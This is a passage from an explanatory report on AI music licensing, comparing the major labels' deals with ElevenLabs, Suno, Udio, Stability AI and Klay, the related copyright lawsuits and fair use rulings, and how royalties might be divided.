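Investors nevertheless value ElevenLabs more highly relative to its revenue, at about 37 times recurring revenue compared with 18 times for Suno. Suno's multiple would be even lower if its revenue grew between February and June. The lawsuits and ElevenLabs' fast-growing voice-agent business may each explain part of the gap. Suno has no comparable business to rely on if a court orders it to pay heavy damages or withdraw v6.

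Suno and ElevenLabs each lack the catalog that the other can use for remixes. A fan could not combine a Warner artist's vocal with a Universal artist's backing track under Suno's licenses or, as far as anyone knows, under ElevenLabs'. Udio has licenses from both labels, so it could offer that mashup if everyone with rights in the two songs agreed.

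## Where do Stability AI and Klay stand?

The major labels have also made deals with Stability AI and Klay, two AI companies they did not sue in 2024. Stability AI builds tools for professional musicians, and all three majors bought shares in it in August 2026. Klay, a Los Angeles start-up, licensed music from all three before it had opened a service to the public. The labels had no lawsuit to use as leverage against either company, and neither is known to have had an unlicensed music product the labels wanted shut down.

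### Stability AI turned from images to music

Stability AI is best known for Stable Diffusion, the image generator it released in 2022. Overspending and internal conflict nearly destroyed the company, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, left in 2024. Sean Parker, who co-founded the file-sharing service Napster, took part in an $80 million rescue, according to 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026). He is now executive chairman. Parker, who after Napster became an early investor in Spotify, calls his younger self an "outlaw renegade" in The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music*, but he promises to work within the rules this time.

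Stability AI announced an alliance with Universal on October 30, 2025, the day after Universal settled with Udio. The companies would study what artists need from recording and songwriting tools, then develop "fully licensed, commercially safe" ones (Stability AI, 2025). Universal's Michael Nash said the company would consider only tools from developers who had trained their models responsibly. Warner announced a similar alliance with Stability on November 19, also focused on professional tools and "ethically trained models" (Stability AI, 2025).

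Both alliances were agreements to do research together, which is much less than Universal granted Udio. Neither announcement named a product, launch date or price, mentioned any payment between the companies, or said that Stability could train on the label's catalog.

Stability mainly needs training licenses from the labels. It may need fewer rights than a remix service does, because a producer who wants a string part for a new track isn't altering a famous recording.

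### The music behind Stable Audio 3.0

Stability released its current music models, Stable Audio 3.0, on May 20, 2026. They can make tracks longer than six minutes, twice the limit of the 2024 version, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. They produce instrumental music and sound effects, but not songs with vocals.

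The models can also replace part of a recording. If a producer likes a three-minute track except for the 20 seconds before the last chorus, they can mark those 20 seconds and the model will generate new music that fits what comes before and after. Stability's researchers trained the models to do this by hiding sections of recordings and having the models fill the gaps.

Stability has been unusually open about its training data. The technical report *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists 806,284 audio files from AudioSparx, a licensing library, and about 473,000 recordings from Freesound, a site where people share sounds under Creative Commons licenses. It lists no major-label catalog. Universal and Warner had been Stability's partners for six months by then, but their music apparently was not used in the product. ElevenLabs started similarly, training its first music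 model on production music.

Stability describes the data as "fully licensed", which is accurate if Creative Commons licenses count. But those licenses let anyone use a recording for free on certain conditions, and more than a third of the files came from Freesound, so their creators may have earned nothing from the training. Some uploaders may also have shared music they didn't own. To reduce that risk, Evans and colleagues used software to flag recordings with at least 30 seconds of likely music, had an outside company check those for copyrighted material, and removed what it found. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that a Creative Commons license does not guarantee that all other rights in a recording are cleared.

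Anyone can download three of the four models and run them on their own computer. Stability can't switch off a copy that someone has already saved, so this is nearly the opposite of a walled garden. Universal probably tolerates it because the models weren't trained on its music. It would have good reason to object if Stability released a downloadable model trained on Universal recordings.

In August 2026 Stability added a more advanced web editor and a plugin that puts the generator inside music software such as Logic Pro or Ableton Live. Users own what they make and can distribute it freely, according to Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*. They can also load existing audio and ask for variations, but if a producer loaded a Universal hit, Stability's terms could not give them rights in that recording or its composition.

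Both tools were test versions. Cheng (2026), in *Stability AI CEO*, reported that Stability's chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, had predicted that within a year its tools would be essential to making all music. In early December, two months after his prediction, Stability AI was still inviting visitors to its homepage to try the beta.

### The labels' investment

On August 25, 2026, Stability AI announced that it had raised $76 million from a group that included Universal, Sony, Warner and the games publisher Electronic Arts, bringing its total since June 2024 to $232 million (Stability AI, 2026). Sony had no announced partnership with the company before it invested, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*.

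Stability did not say how much each label paid or what the company was worth, so outsiders can't work out how much of it the labels own. Their stakes are probably small. Stability named 11 investors in the round, and an equal split would have been about $7 million each. None of the five board members it listed works for a label, although investors can get other rights, such as regular financial reports, without a board seat.

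It is unclear whether the labels also licensed their music to Stability for training. 24matins reported that all three did so as part of the investment. Stability's announcement doesn't mention this, though the company advertises its licensed data and would have had good reason to. The report could still be right if Stability agreed to keep the licenses private. If it is right, Stability has training rights from as many major labels as Klay. Until one of the companies confirms it, it is safer to conclude only that the labels own shares in Stability and that two of them are helping to design its tools.

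### What a label gains by owning shares

A license usually pays a label for as long as an AI company uses its music. Shares become more valuable if the company does, even if the growth has nothing to do with that label's songs. Stability also makes image, video and 3D models, so the labels now have a financial stake in those businesses too.

Whether a label will go easy on a company it partly owns depends on the size of its stake. Suppose a label owns 3% of an AI company and persuades it to pay an extra $1 million a year in royalties. The company's annual profit falls by $1 million, ignoring tax. If investors value the company at 20 times its profit, its value falls by $20 million and the label's shares lose $600,000. The label takes that loss once but collects the extra $1 million every year, so it should still push for the higher royalty. With a 30% stake, the loss would be $6 million,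 or six years of the extra royalties, and the label might hold back. The majors' stakes in Stability are probably much closer to 3% than to 30%.

A record contract normally gives a performer part of the income from their recordings, but it may not cover profit on shares. If a label accepted shares in place of part of a license fee, it could therefore keep money that it would otherwise have had to split with its artists. Nothing suggests that this happened at Stability, where the labels seem to have bought their shares with cash.

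Owning shares can also give a label conflicting interests. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* noted that Stability still faces copyright lawsuits in other parts of its business. If Stability loses, the labels' shares could fall in value, but the ruling might help Universal and Sony in their case against Suno. The labels presumably care far more about that case than about a small investment.

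Suno could also use the investment to support its monopoly argument against Universal and Sony, since three competing labels own part of the same AI company. There is no evidence that the labels use Stability to coordinate their licensing. Universal licensed ElevenLabs 16 days after Stability announced the investment, so it evidently did not promise Stability that it would avoid other AI audio companies.

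### How Klay signed all three majors

Klay negotiated licenses before launching a product, unlike Suno, which negotiated afterward. It signed an initial agreement with Universal in 2024, then spent more than a year working out licenses with the industry. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform* reports that Klay announced six licenses on November 20, 2025, one with each major label and one with each label's publishing company. The deals made Klay the first AI company to license music from all three majors, according to *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*, from DeepLearning.AI.

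The AP's *Warner, Universal and Sony sign AI licensing deal with Klay* (2025) called Klay "little-known", but the labels were familiar with its managers. Co-founder Thomas Hesse had run Sony Music's digital business. The technology chief, Brian Whitman, had been a senior scientist at Spotify, and Björn Winckler, who leads Klay's AI work, came from Google DeepMind's music projects. Nash said that Universal had played a "supportive role" in developing Klay's product and business model. Universal could therefore ask for changes before Klay had any customers, whereas Udio had to withdraw downloads from people who were already paying for them.

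Klay plans a subscription service. *Major Labels Announce Deal with AI Music Startup* (Moderelli, 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that users would be able to remake songs in different styles. Klay calls the software behind the service a Large Music Model and describes it as "trained entirely on licensed music". The licenses let Klay train on the labels' catalogs of millions of recordings. But Klay used that description the day it announced the licenses, so it is hard to tell whether it had already trained the model on that music or only planned to.

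Because Klay also has agreements with publishers, it can clear songs that most of its rivals would find difficult to clear. For the pop hit in the earlier example, it has agreements with Universal and both writers' publishers, who together control the song. It could also combine a Warner singer's vocal with a Sony artist's backing track.

Klay would still have to leave out a song if one of its writers was with an independent publisher that had not signed. Klay said in November 2025 that it was trying to add independent labels and publishers. Artists may also be able to refuse, depending on terms that Klay and the labels have not published. Because the six agreements are separate, one label may allow something that another forbids, and Klay may design its service around the strictest of them.

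By early December 2026, a year after the announcement, Klay did not appear to have opened the service. Suno had meanwhile released a new generation of models. Because Klay got permission first, it has avoided lawsuits, but it also has no public evidence that anyone wants the product.

### Can Klay trace a track to its sources?

When Universal partnered with Stability, it said it wanted AI products to provide "accurate attribution", meaning a record of whose music contributed to a track. Klay would need a similar record to pay the right people, but its announcement of the licenses did not explain how it would produce one.

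If a subscriber asks for a bossa nova version of a soul hit, Klay can easily record which hit they chose. It is much harder to work out where the bossa nova came from, because the model may have learned the style from thousands of recordings. The owners of those recordings might also expect some credit.

A developer could measure the influence of one recording by training the model again without it and comparing the results. Doing this for every recording would take millions of training runs, so developers have to estimate. One option is to compare the finished track with the catalog and credit the closest matches, but similarity can be misleading. A common rhythm, for example, can make a track resemble a recording that the model was never trained on.

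Modrzejewski and colleagues describe two proposals from researchers. One would base payments on estimates of how much each creator's work influenced the model. In the other, software assembles music from labeled blocks and logs every block it retrieves. The log is more reliable than an estimate, but this approach requires a different kind of generator. They conclude that neither proposal fully explains how training data influences the result or what creators are owed.

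Klay may not need to identify every recording behind a new track, and any claim that it can would need strong evidence. It could pay for each remake using a log of the songs people choose, and pay for training with a simpler formula, as ElevenLabs agreed to do with Kobalt.

### How the five companies compare

| | Licenses from majors | Sued by major labels | What the product does | Can users take tracks away? | Does a label own shares? |
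|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Universal | None known | Makes new songs and remixes independent music; a remix platform with Universal is in development | Yes from existing products, with limits; unknown for the planned platform | Unknown |
| Suno | Warner | Yes; Warner settled, Universal and Sony are still suing | Makes new songs | Yes for paying users, mostly with monthly limits | Unknown |
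| Udio | Universal and Warner | Yes; Universal settled | Makes new songs; a remix service is planned or under way | No | Unknown |
| Stability AI | Unconfirmed report of training licenses from all three | None known | Makes and edits instrumental music and sound effects | Yes | Yes, all three majors |
| Klay | Universal, Sony and Warner | None known | Planned service for remaking songs | Unknown | Unknown |

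Udio had named its remix app Starstruck by June 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Berklees AI Music Summit Sparks Debate Over AIs Role* (2026), but it is unclear whether Udio has released it. The last column has many unknowns because private companies don't have to publish a full list of their shareholders. In its report on the ElevenLabs deal, Music Business Worldwide named no record label among the investors.

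ElevenLabs has one known major-label partner, while Klay has three. This is a disadvantage for a remix service because fans will look for their favorite songs, many of which belong to Sony or Warner. Sony and Warner have both licensed Klay, so they don't object in principle to licensing an AI company. Sony has been the most cautious, and Klay appears to have the only confirmed Sony license among the five.

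As a business, ElevenLabs is far ahead of Klay, with large revenue from its existing products and a remix app that is already open. It can afford to pay Sony and Warner large advances. If it tried to win them over with shares, those would be more expensive for the labels than Stability's were. At ElevenLabs' September valuation of $22 billion, the entire $76 million that Stability raised would buy about a third of 1% of the company.

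Klay has the better catalog, and ElevenLabs has more money and customers, but neither appears to have started selling a remix service with major-label songs. ElevenLabs could match Klay's catalog by signing two more contracts, which may take a long time. Klay has to finish its service and persuade people to pay for it.

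## Do these deals turn lawsuit targets into paying customers?

Angelo wrote in the summary of the Semafor article on the ElevenLabs deal that such licenses can turn AI music companies "from the targets of lawsuits to paying customers." That fits Universal's deal with Udio well but fits Suno only partly. It doesn't fit ElevenLabs, which no major label is known to have sued.

The three major labels each sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, which made six disputes. Three ended in licenses, from Universal and Warner to Udio and from Warner to Suno, and the other three continue. Universal also licensed ElevenLabs, and all three majors licensed Klay. Four of the seven confirmed major-label licenses among these companies therefore went to companies the majors had not sued. The majors have not sued Stability AI either, but it is unclear whether it has licenses from them or only investment.

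### A company can be a customer and a target at once

Udio has moved furthest from defendant to customer. In June 2026 it added a deal with the National Music Publishers' Association, a US trade group, to its earlier licenses, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Sony still filed a second case against Udio on July 20, arguing that the company's "belated embrace of licensing" only underlined how unlawful its earlier copying had been, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

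Sony's chairman, Rob Stringer, has said AI companies should get licenses directly from rights holders before they launch a product, as Klay did. Udio can no longer meet that standard, though Sony might still settle for enough money. David Israelite, who runs the publishers' association, said his group would both sue "bad AI actors" and license good partners, and that the two did not conflict.

Suno's license from Warner gave it even less protection. Universal and Sony added claims to their first suit against Suno in August 2026 and filed a second in September. A popular song generator may also have copied music from thousands of other owners.

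### Did the lawsuits persuade ElevenLabs to pay?

Neither Universal nor ElevenLabs has said that the suits against other companies influenced their deal, but the timing of ElevenLabs' first licenses suggests that the suits may have influenced those. ElevenLabs announced its agreements with Merlin and Kobalt in August 2025, a little over a year after the major labels sued Suno and Udio, and the same month it told a judge it had settled with the audiobook narrators. Its business customers wanted music that would not get them sued, and the two well-known lawsuits made such music easier to sell.

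The lawsuits explain less about the Universal license. They concern training, but the planned platform lets fans alter famous recordings, which would require permission even if Suno won every argument about fair use. ElevenLabs could also have declined the license and kept selling its existing products. It was closer to an ordinary customer, such as a film studio that wants a song for a soundtrack, than to a defendant paying to settle a lawsuit.

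### How a list of songs becomes a $9 billion claim

The labels' 2024 complaint against Suno named 560 recordings. According to PayAuthors, the labels say these were only examples because Suno would not disclose its training data. After they got access to that data through the court process, they searched it for their recordings using the fingerprinting service Audible Magic. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reported that in May 2026 the labels asked to add 61,026 of these recordings to the case, calling them "only a small fraction" of the matches.

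On August 18, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let the labels add recordings to their suit against Suno, because the additions would complicate and delay a case that was already well advanced. A New York judge had refused a similar request from Sony in its case against Udio in June. Both judges left the labels free to sue separately. The labels then filed a second suit against Suno, which lists 60,202 recordings, and a second against Udio, which lists 30,117.

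The long lists matter because US law sets statutory damages per work. The table multiplies the number of works on each list by the minimum of $750, the usual maximum of $30,000 and the maximum of $150,000 for willful infringement. It also uses $3,000, roughly what the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay per book when it settled with authors in 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026).

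| Lawsuit | Recordings | At $750 | At $3,000 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno, first | 560 | $420,000 | $1.7 million | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| Suno, second | 60,202 | $45.2 million | $180.6 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |
| Udio, first | 333 | $249,750 | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $50.0 million |
| Udio, second | 30,117 | $22.6 million | $90.4 million | $903.5 million | $4.52 billion |

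The last column shows the most the labels could be awarded. To get that much, they would have to win on every recording, prove that the infringement was willful, and persuade the court to award the maximum each time. A company that reasonably believed its copying was fair use has a decent argument that it did not infringe willfully. The number of works could also shrink if the court counted an album as one work, or if the 560 still include recordings from Warner, which has settled.

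Even so, the larger number matters because Suno could not pay it. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026, so it could pay $84 million and carry on, but $9 billion is well above its $5.4 billion valuation. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) described the labels' hope that the risk of such a bill would push Suno to settle, take licenses and change its business. At Anthropic's rate per work, though, Suno would owe about $181 million for the second list, which it could probably afford. The threat therefore depends heavily on how far above that rate a court might set damages and how many more of the matches the labels decide to sue over.

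The labels also accuse both companies of stream ripping from YouTube, and Sony is asking for up to $2,500 for each time Udio allegedly got around YouTube's protections. If every recording in the second suits involved one such act, the same rate would add about $75 million to the claim against Udio and $151 million to the one against Suno. These sums are small compared with the billions for copying, but a court might award them even if it found that the training was fair use, because circumvention is a separate violation.

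### What judges decided about books

The best-known US rulings on AI training concern language models and books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case authors brought over the training of Anthropic's model, Claude, that using the books to train it was fair use. He called this purpose "quintessentially transformative" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). He compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer.

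Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, according to BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic then faced statutory damages on a huge number of books, and it settled for $1.5 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The U.S. copyright lawsuits against AI companies continue unabated* (2025) argued that the mixed decision therefore worked out better for the authors than for Anthropic, even though Anthropic had won on training.

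Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but his reasoning was less favorable to the industry. He thought it was hard to justify copying books without permission to build a very valuable product that could generate endless competing works. Meta won because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, concluded that future plaintiffs would need such evidence, particularly of "dilution", the loss of sales when a large number of new works compete with existing ones.

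The judges disagreed about market dilution. Alsup thought authors had no more grounds to complain about competition from a trained model than about schools teaching children to write well. Chhabria thought this comparison ignored how much a model can produce. The disagreement matters more for music than for most books because song generators are designed to produce new songs.

In a third ruling, a Delaware judge found that the AI company Ross Intelligence had no fair use defense for using Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a research tool. The tool did not generate text as Claude does, but it competed with Thomson Reuters. An appeals court heard the case on June 11, 2026, according to a table by the law professor Contreras (2026).

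### Why songs may be different

In early 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* described a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose AI model is highly transformative. Suno's model is not general-purpose. Unlike Claude, which can read contracts and write software or poems, it makes music, and Suno trained it on music that its customers might otherwise have played.

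Suno and Udio both defend their copying as an internal step in making a new product. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026), the labels disclaim any argument that Suno's songs themselves infringe, and claim instead that those songs reduce the labels' share of streaming. The disclaimer makes the defense easier in one respect. Suno can answer the streaming claim by arguing that Congress deliberately left imitation of a recording legal, so losing listeners to an imitation is ordinary competition. The labels can reply that a human imitator doesn't need to copy millions of recordings first, and that fair use is supposed to consider how the copying affects their market.

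The labels' evidence of harm is mixed. The complaint in the second suit cites a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads in July 2026. But those tracks may get few plays. Believe's chief executive put AI music at less than 0.5% of streams in April, and royalties depend on streams. If that figure still holds, the labels will have to argue mainly about future losses, which are harder to prove.

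The labels may have a stronger case on stream ripping. Udio, like Suno, admits getting training data from YouTube but denies breaking the law. If a judge rules that fair use doesn't cover those downloads, as Alsup did with the pirated books, the labels could recover damages even if training on lawfully obtained recordings is fair use.

The separate circumvention claim depends on whether YouTube's "rolling cipher" controls access to the music or only prevents copying. The cipher is a changing code that YouTube's player has to solve before YouTube sends it a video's audio, and downloading tools solve it too. US law prohibits people from bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Since anyone can play most YouTube videos for free, the companies can argue that the cipher only prevents copying. The labels can argue that it controls access because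 a computer can't get the audio without solving the code.

Judges have let this claim go forward against both companies without deciding who is right. Saylor found it plausible but said he needed to know more about how YouTube's measures and Suno's tools work. In April, Judge Alvin Hellerstein reached much the same view in the first Udio case.

### Do the licenses themselves weaken fair use?

The labels' argument that Suno's own licenses weaken its fair use defense is somewhat circular. AI companies have to pay for training only if it isn't fair use, so a label can't disprove fair use merely by pointing to the fees it would have received.

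In March 2025, music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics while their case continued. She said they were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled whether training was fair use (Brittain, 2025). Judges Alsup and Chhabria likewise declined to count lost training fees as harm in the book cases.

The labels have more evidence than those authors did, since several AI companies now pay for music and the market is no longer hypothetical. But a license that settles a lawsuit is weak evidence of what a company would pay voluntarily, because part of the price is for ending the suit. Klay's and ElevenLabs' deals are better evidence, since nobody is known to have sued either company over music. The labels might therefore use ElevenLabs' license to argue that Suno should have bought one. That argument would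 be stronger if the labels could show that the license covers training, but ElevenLabs and Universal haven't disclosed whether it does.

Suno accuses the labels of copyright misuse, saying they use their catalogs to win anti-AI terms from streaming services. If that defense succeeds, the labels won't be able to enforce their copyrights until the misuse ends. In October, Suno asked a court to make Apple answer questions about its licensing talks with Universal and Sony, and about whether it had considered running Apple Music without one of their catalogs. Apple, which isn't a party to the case, objected. Even if Suno gets useful answers, tough negotiation by a company with a popular catalog isn't by itself misuse.

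### What the Munich court decided

The German ruling against Suno on July 31, 2026, came in a case brought by GEMA, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers. The case concerned six well-known compositions, not recordings. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*, GEMA gave Suno's generator each song's title, its original lyrics and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, and the results closely resembled the originals.

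GEMA had supplied the lyrics, so matching lyrics prove little. The matching melodies are stronger evidence because they had to come from somewhere else. Suno argued that its model holds only mathematical patterns and that users are responsible for what they request. The court found that the model had memorized the songs and that storing them there was unlawful copying. It also found Suno responsible for the results because such simple requests produced them repeatedly. Suno must stop using the songs without permission and pay damages. It must also disclose the revenue it made from infringement, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026).

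Because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the court also applied US law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defense, as Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* explained. This went further than many observers would have expected. American judges don't have to follow a German court's reading of their law, and Suno can still appeal. The ruling probably matters more in Europe, where GEMA is now in a strong position to sell Suno a license.

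It may also matter to ElevenLabs, because GEMA may control some of the composition rights a remix service would need in Germany, and Universal can't license those.

### The other owners who are suing

Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, has also made a claim against Suno. In the United States, the musician Anthony Justice and the company 5th Wheel Records are suing Suno on behalf of a larger group of recording owners, according to Mishcon de Reya, and plaintiffs led by the musician Woulard have sued both Suno and Udio in Illinois. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that groups that own music rights connected with Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued Suno in early November 2026. Even if Suno settled with Universal and Sony, it could still have several of these cases to fight.

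Anthropic has paid copyright owners a great deal without becoming a customer of the music industry. Its $1.5 billion settlement compensated authors for past copying but did not license future training. By September 2026 it faced five lawsuits over music. Universal's publishing company, Concord and ABKCO had filed two, BMG and Round Hill Music had filed one each, and the publishing arms of Sony and Warner had filed the fifth.

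Sony and Warner's publishers accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and licensed lyric sites. They want up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed song and up to $25,000 for each time the company removed copyright information from one. They also argue that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small to deter Anthropic and that the company treats such payments as a cost of doing business. Anthropic rejects the allegations and says the suit recycles claims from earlier cases.

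None of the five suits is known to have produced a music license so far. On November 4, a judge dismissed the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to revise it and try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### When US courts might decide

Judge Lee could be the first to rule on music, in the publishers' original case against Anthropic. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers want her to find that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output. Anthropic wants her to find that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude reproduces.

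Lee heard both sides on October 21. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that the publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months and that the results could crowd out human songwriters. Lee asked how this showed that demand for the publishers' own songs was at risk. Anthropic's lawyer said the publishers had identified no specific harm. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that Lee seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She does not appear to have ruled by early December.

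A win for Anthropic would help Suno less than a loss would hurt it. Anthropic can argue that lyrics help Claude understand language for use in science, business and education. Suno can't make that argument, so its training will look worse if Claude's is not fair use. If Lee rules for Anthropic because Claude has so many other uses, Universal and Sony can argue that Suno doesn't have them.

Another ruling may come from New York, where The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside organizations on November 6. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government is among those supporting OpenAI's position,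 and that several of the briefs attack the dilution theory the labels rely on. Stein's decision would not bind the judge in the Udio case, who sits in the same district, but she would probably read it closely.

Suno's own case is likely to take longer. As of March 2026, the two sides had until January 8, 2027, to ask for a ruling without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary Judgment Calendar for AI copyright cases* (2026). The deadline later moved to April 9. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on October 30 Saylor moved it again, to June 22, 2027, with the first expert reports due on January 28. Each side will then need time to answer the other, so a decision before the second half of 2027 seems unlikely. The loser will probably appeal.

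The same day, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he decides on fair use in the first, a possibility his August order had mentioned. A pause would let Suno argue the main legal issue while only 560 recordings were at stake. Winning might defeat most of the second suit, and if Suno lost, it would know that before negotiating over the other 60,202 recordings. Saylor does not appear to have ruled on the request as of early December.

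According to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026), the court in the first Udio case has postponed all conferences without setting new dates, but a new judge, Jeannette Vargas, has ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its users' requests and the resulting tracks by December 18, 2026. If the sample confirms the Udio chief executive's remark that more than 90% of users ask for the style of a favorite artist or song, Sony will have better evidence that Udio's tracks compete with the music Udio copied.

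### What a ruling would do to the price of a license

A company that has not yet copied any music can buy a license, train without one, or do without the music. Suppose, with invented figures, that training on a label's catalog would earn an AI company an extra $10 million. If it trained without permission and later lost in court, it would have to pay $40 million. It also wants to run a remix service worth $15 million before license fees, which would require an output license however the courts rule on training.

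| Chance that the label would win | Expected cost of training without a license | Most it would pay to train | Most it would pay for both licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $15 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $4 million | $19 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| 100% | $40 million | $10 million | $25 million |

The price of the training license stops rising once the label has a 25% chance of winning in court, because the catalog is worth $10 million to the company, which would do without it rather than pay more. ElevenLabs is in roughly this position. It has already built a music model from other sources, so even a complete victory for the labels would not let Universal charge whatever it liked.

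Suno has already copied the music, so doing without it now wouldn't remove the legal risk. In this example, with a 50% chance of losing, Suno would pay up to $20 million just to end the lawsuit, before paying anything for future use. Suing therefore gives a label much more power over Suno than over ElevenLabs, and Semafor's description fits Suno better.

If Suno won on fair use, the value of a training license would fall sharply, but perhaps not to zero, because an AI company would still need lawful copies. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them, and an AI music company might try the same with CDs. Universal's catalog has more than 3 million tracks, so buying them all at an assumed $1 each would cost about $3 million, if they were all on sale. Universal could still charge for convenience, or for things a CD doesn't contain, such as the separate vocal and drum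 tracks from a recording session, but it would struggle to charge much more than that for permission to train.

A mixed ruling could have a similar effect. If the court found that training was fair use but stream ripping was not, Suno might owe the labels a large sum for its past ripping, while new companies could train cheaply on copies they bought. The labels would then lose much of the market for future training licenses.

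The part of ElevenLabs' license that lets fans alter Universal's songs should hold its value however courts rule on AI training. If Universal lost on training, it could even charge more for this part to make up some of the lost income, but not so much that the remix service was no longer worth running. Any price change would probably have to wait until the contract came up for renewal, unless the two companies agreed to adjust the price after a ruling.

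## Who gets paid, and how is the share worked out?

Fans pay the remix service, which pays the companies that control the recording and the composition. Those companies then pay the singer and the songwriter, sometimes under contracts signed before AI music existed. The studio musicians who played on the record may get nothing, and their union is suing Universal and Warner over that.

### Following ten dollars

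The figures in this example are invented. A fan pays $10 a month for a remix service and reworks only one song. The service keeps $4 and passes on $6. Half of that goes to the label and half to the publisher, the same equal split that Kobalt negotiated with ElevenLabs. The singer's contract gives her 20% of what the label receives. The publisher keeps 20% of what it receives and pays the rest to the songwriter.

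| Who | Keeps |
|---|---|
| Remix service | $4.00 |
| Label | $2.40 |
| Singer | $0.60 |
| Publisher | $0.60 |
| Songwriter | $2.40 |
| Session musicians | $0 |

The songwriter gets four times as much as the singer because publishers usually keep a smaller share of what they collect than labels do. The session musicians normally earn a fee for the day's work and own no copyright in the recording. They share in later income only if a union agreement or their own contract entitles them to it.

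The singer's 60 cents also depends on how her contract classifies the money. Many recording contracts give the artist a much higher rate, often half, when a label licenses a recording to another company instead of selling it. At that rate she would get $1.50. A contract from 1995 won't mention AI, so she and the label could easily disagree about which rate applies.

She may not receive any cash for a while either. A label usually keeps an artist's royalties until they have covered the advance it paid, a process called recoupment. Manatt advises artists to ask whether AI income will count toward these balances. If the singer still owed $60,000 and earned 60 cents of every $10 spent, fans of her songs would have to spend $1 million on the service before she received any cash, though her share would reduce her balance in the meantime.

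### Three ways to divide the same money

Suppose a service owes $30,000 for one month's use of 100 recordings, of which a pop star made 20, a jazz trio 60 and a folk singer 20. Of the 10,000 remixes fans made that month, 8,000 were of the star's songs, 500 of the trio's and 1,500 of the folk singer's. The service uses attribution software to estimate how much each recording influenced the model's output. The software attributes 30% of the influence to the star's recordings, 50% to the trio's and 20% to the folk singer's.

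| Act | Flat fee per recording | Payment per use | Payment by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop star | $6,000 | $24,000 | $9,000 |
| Jazz trio | $18,000 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Folk singer | $6,000 | $4,500 | $6,000 |

The trio would earn 12 times as much from a flat fee as from payment per use. Fans rarely choose its songs, but it supplied most of the recordings, and the model may have learned a lot about harmony from them.

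A flat fee is the easiest to calculate, and rights holders get it even if the service has no customers, but it doesn't rise if the service becomes popular. Payment per use rises with demand and needs only a log of the songs fans choose, so it suits remixes. It doesn't work for a generator of new songs, because the customer never picks a recording. Attribution is meant to solve that problem, but the payments are only as accurate as the software's estimates.

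A contract can combine these methods. But if ElevenLabs uses Universal's recordings only as material for remixes, it may not need attribution software.

### How reliable is attribution?

Retraining a model without a particular recording to measure its influence is too expensive to repeat for a whole catalog, and the result can be misleading. Suppose two funk records have almost the same drum pattern. If the developer removes one, the model still learns the pattern from the other, and its output hardly changes. The test therefore gives each record almost no credit, although removing both would have clearly changed the output.

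A fairer test would remove many different groups of recordings and average the results. But just 30 recordings can form more than a billion groups, so developers have to estimate from a small sample or find a shortcut.

Errors matter more when the shares are tiny. If a model learned from a million recordings, the average recording would earn 3 cents of the $30,000. An error too small to notice in the whole pool could double that payment or eliminate it. Estimates for an entire catalog are probably more dependable because some of the errors cancel out. Attribution may therefore work better for dividing money between record companies than between individual musicians.

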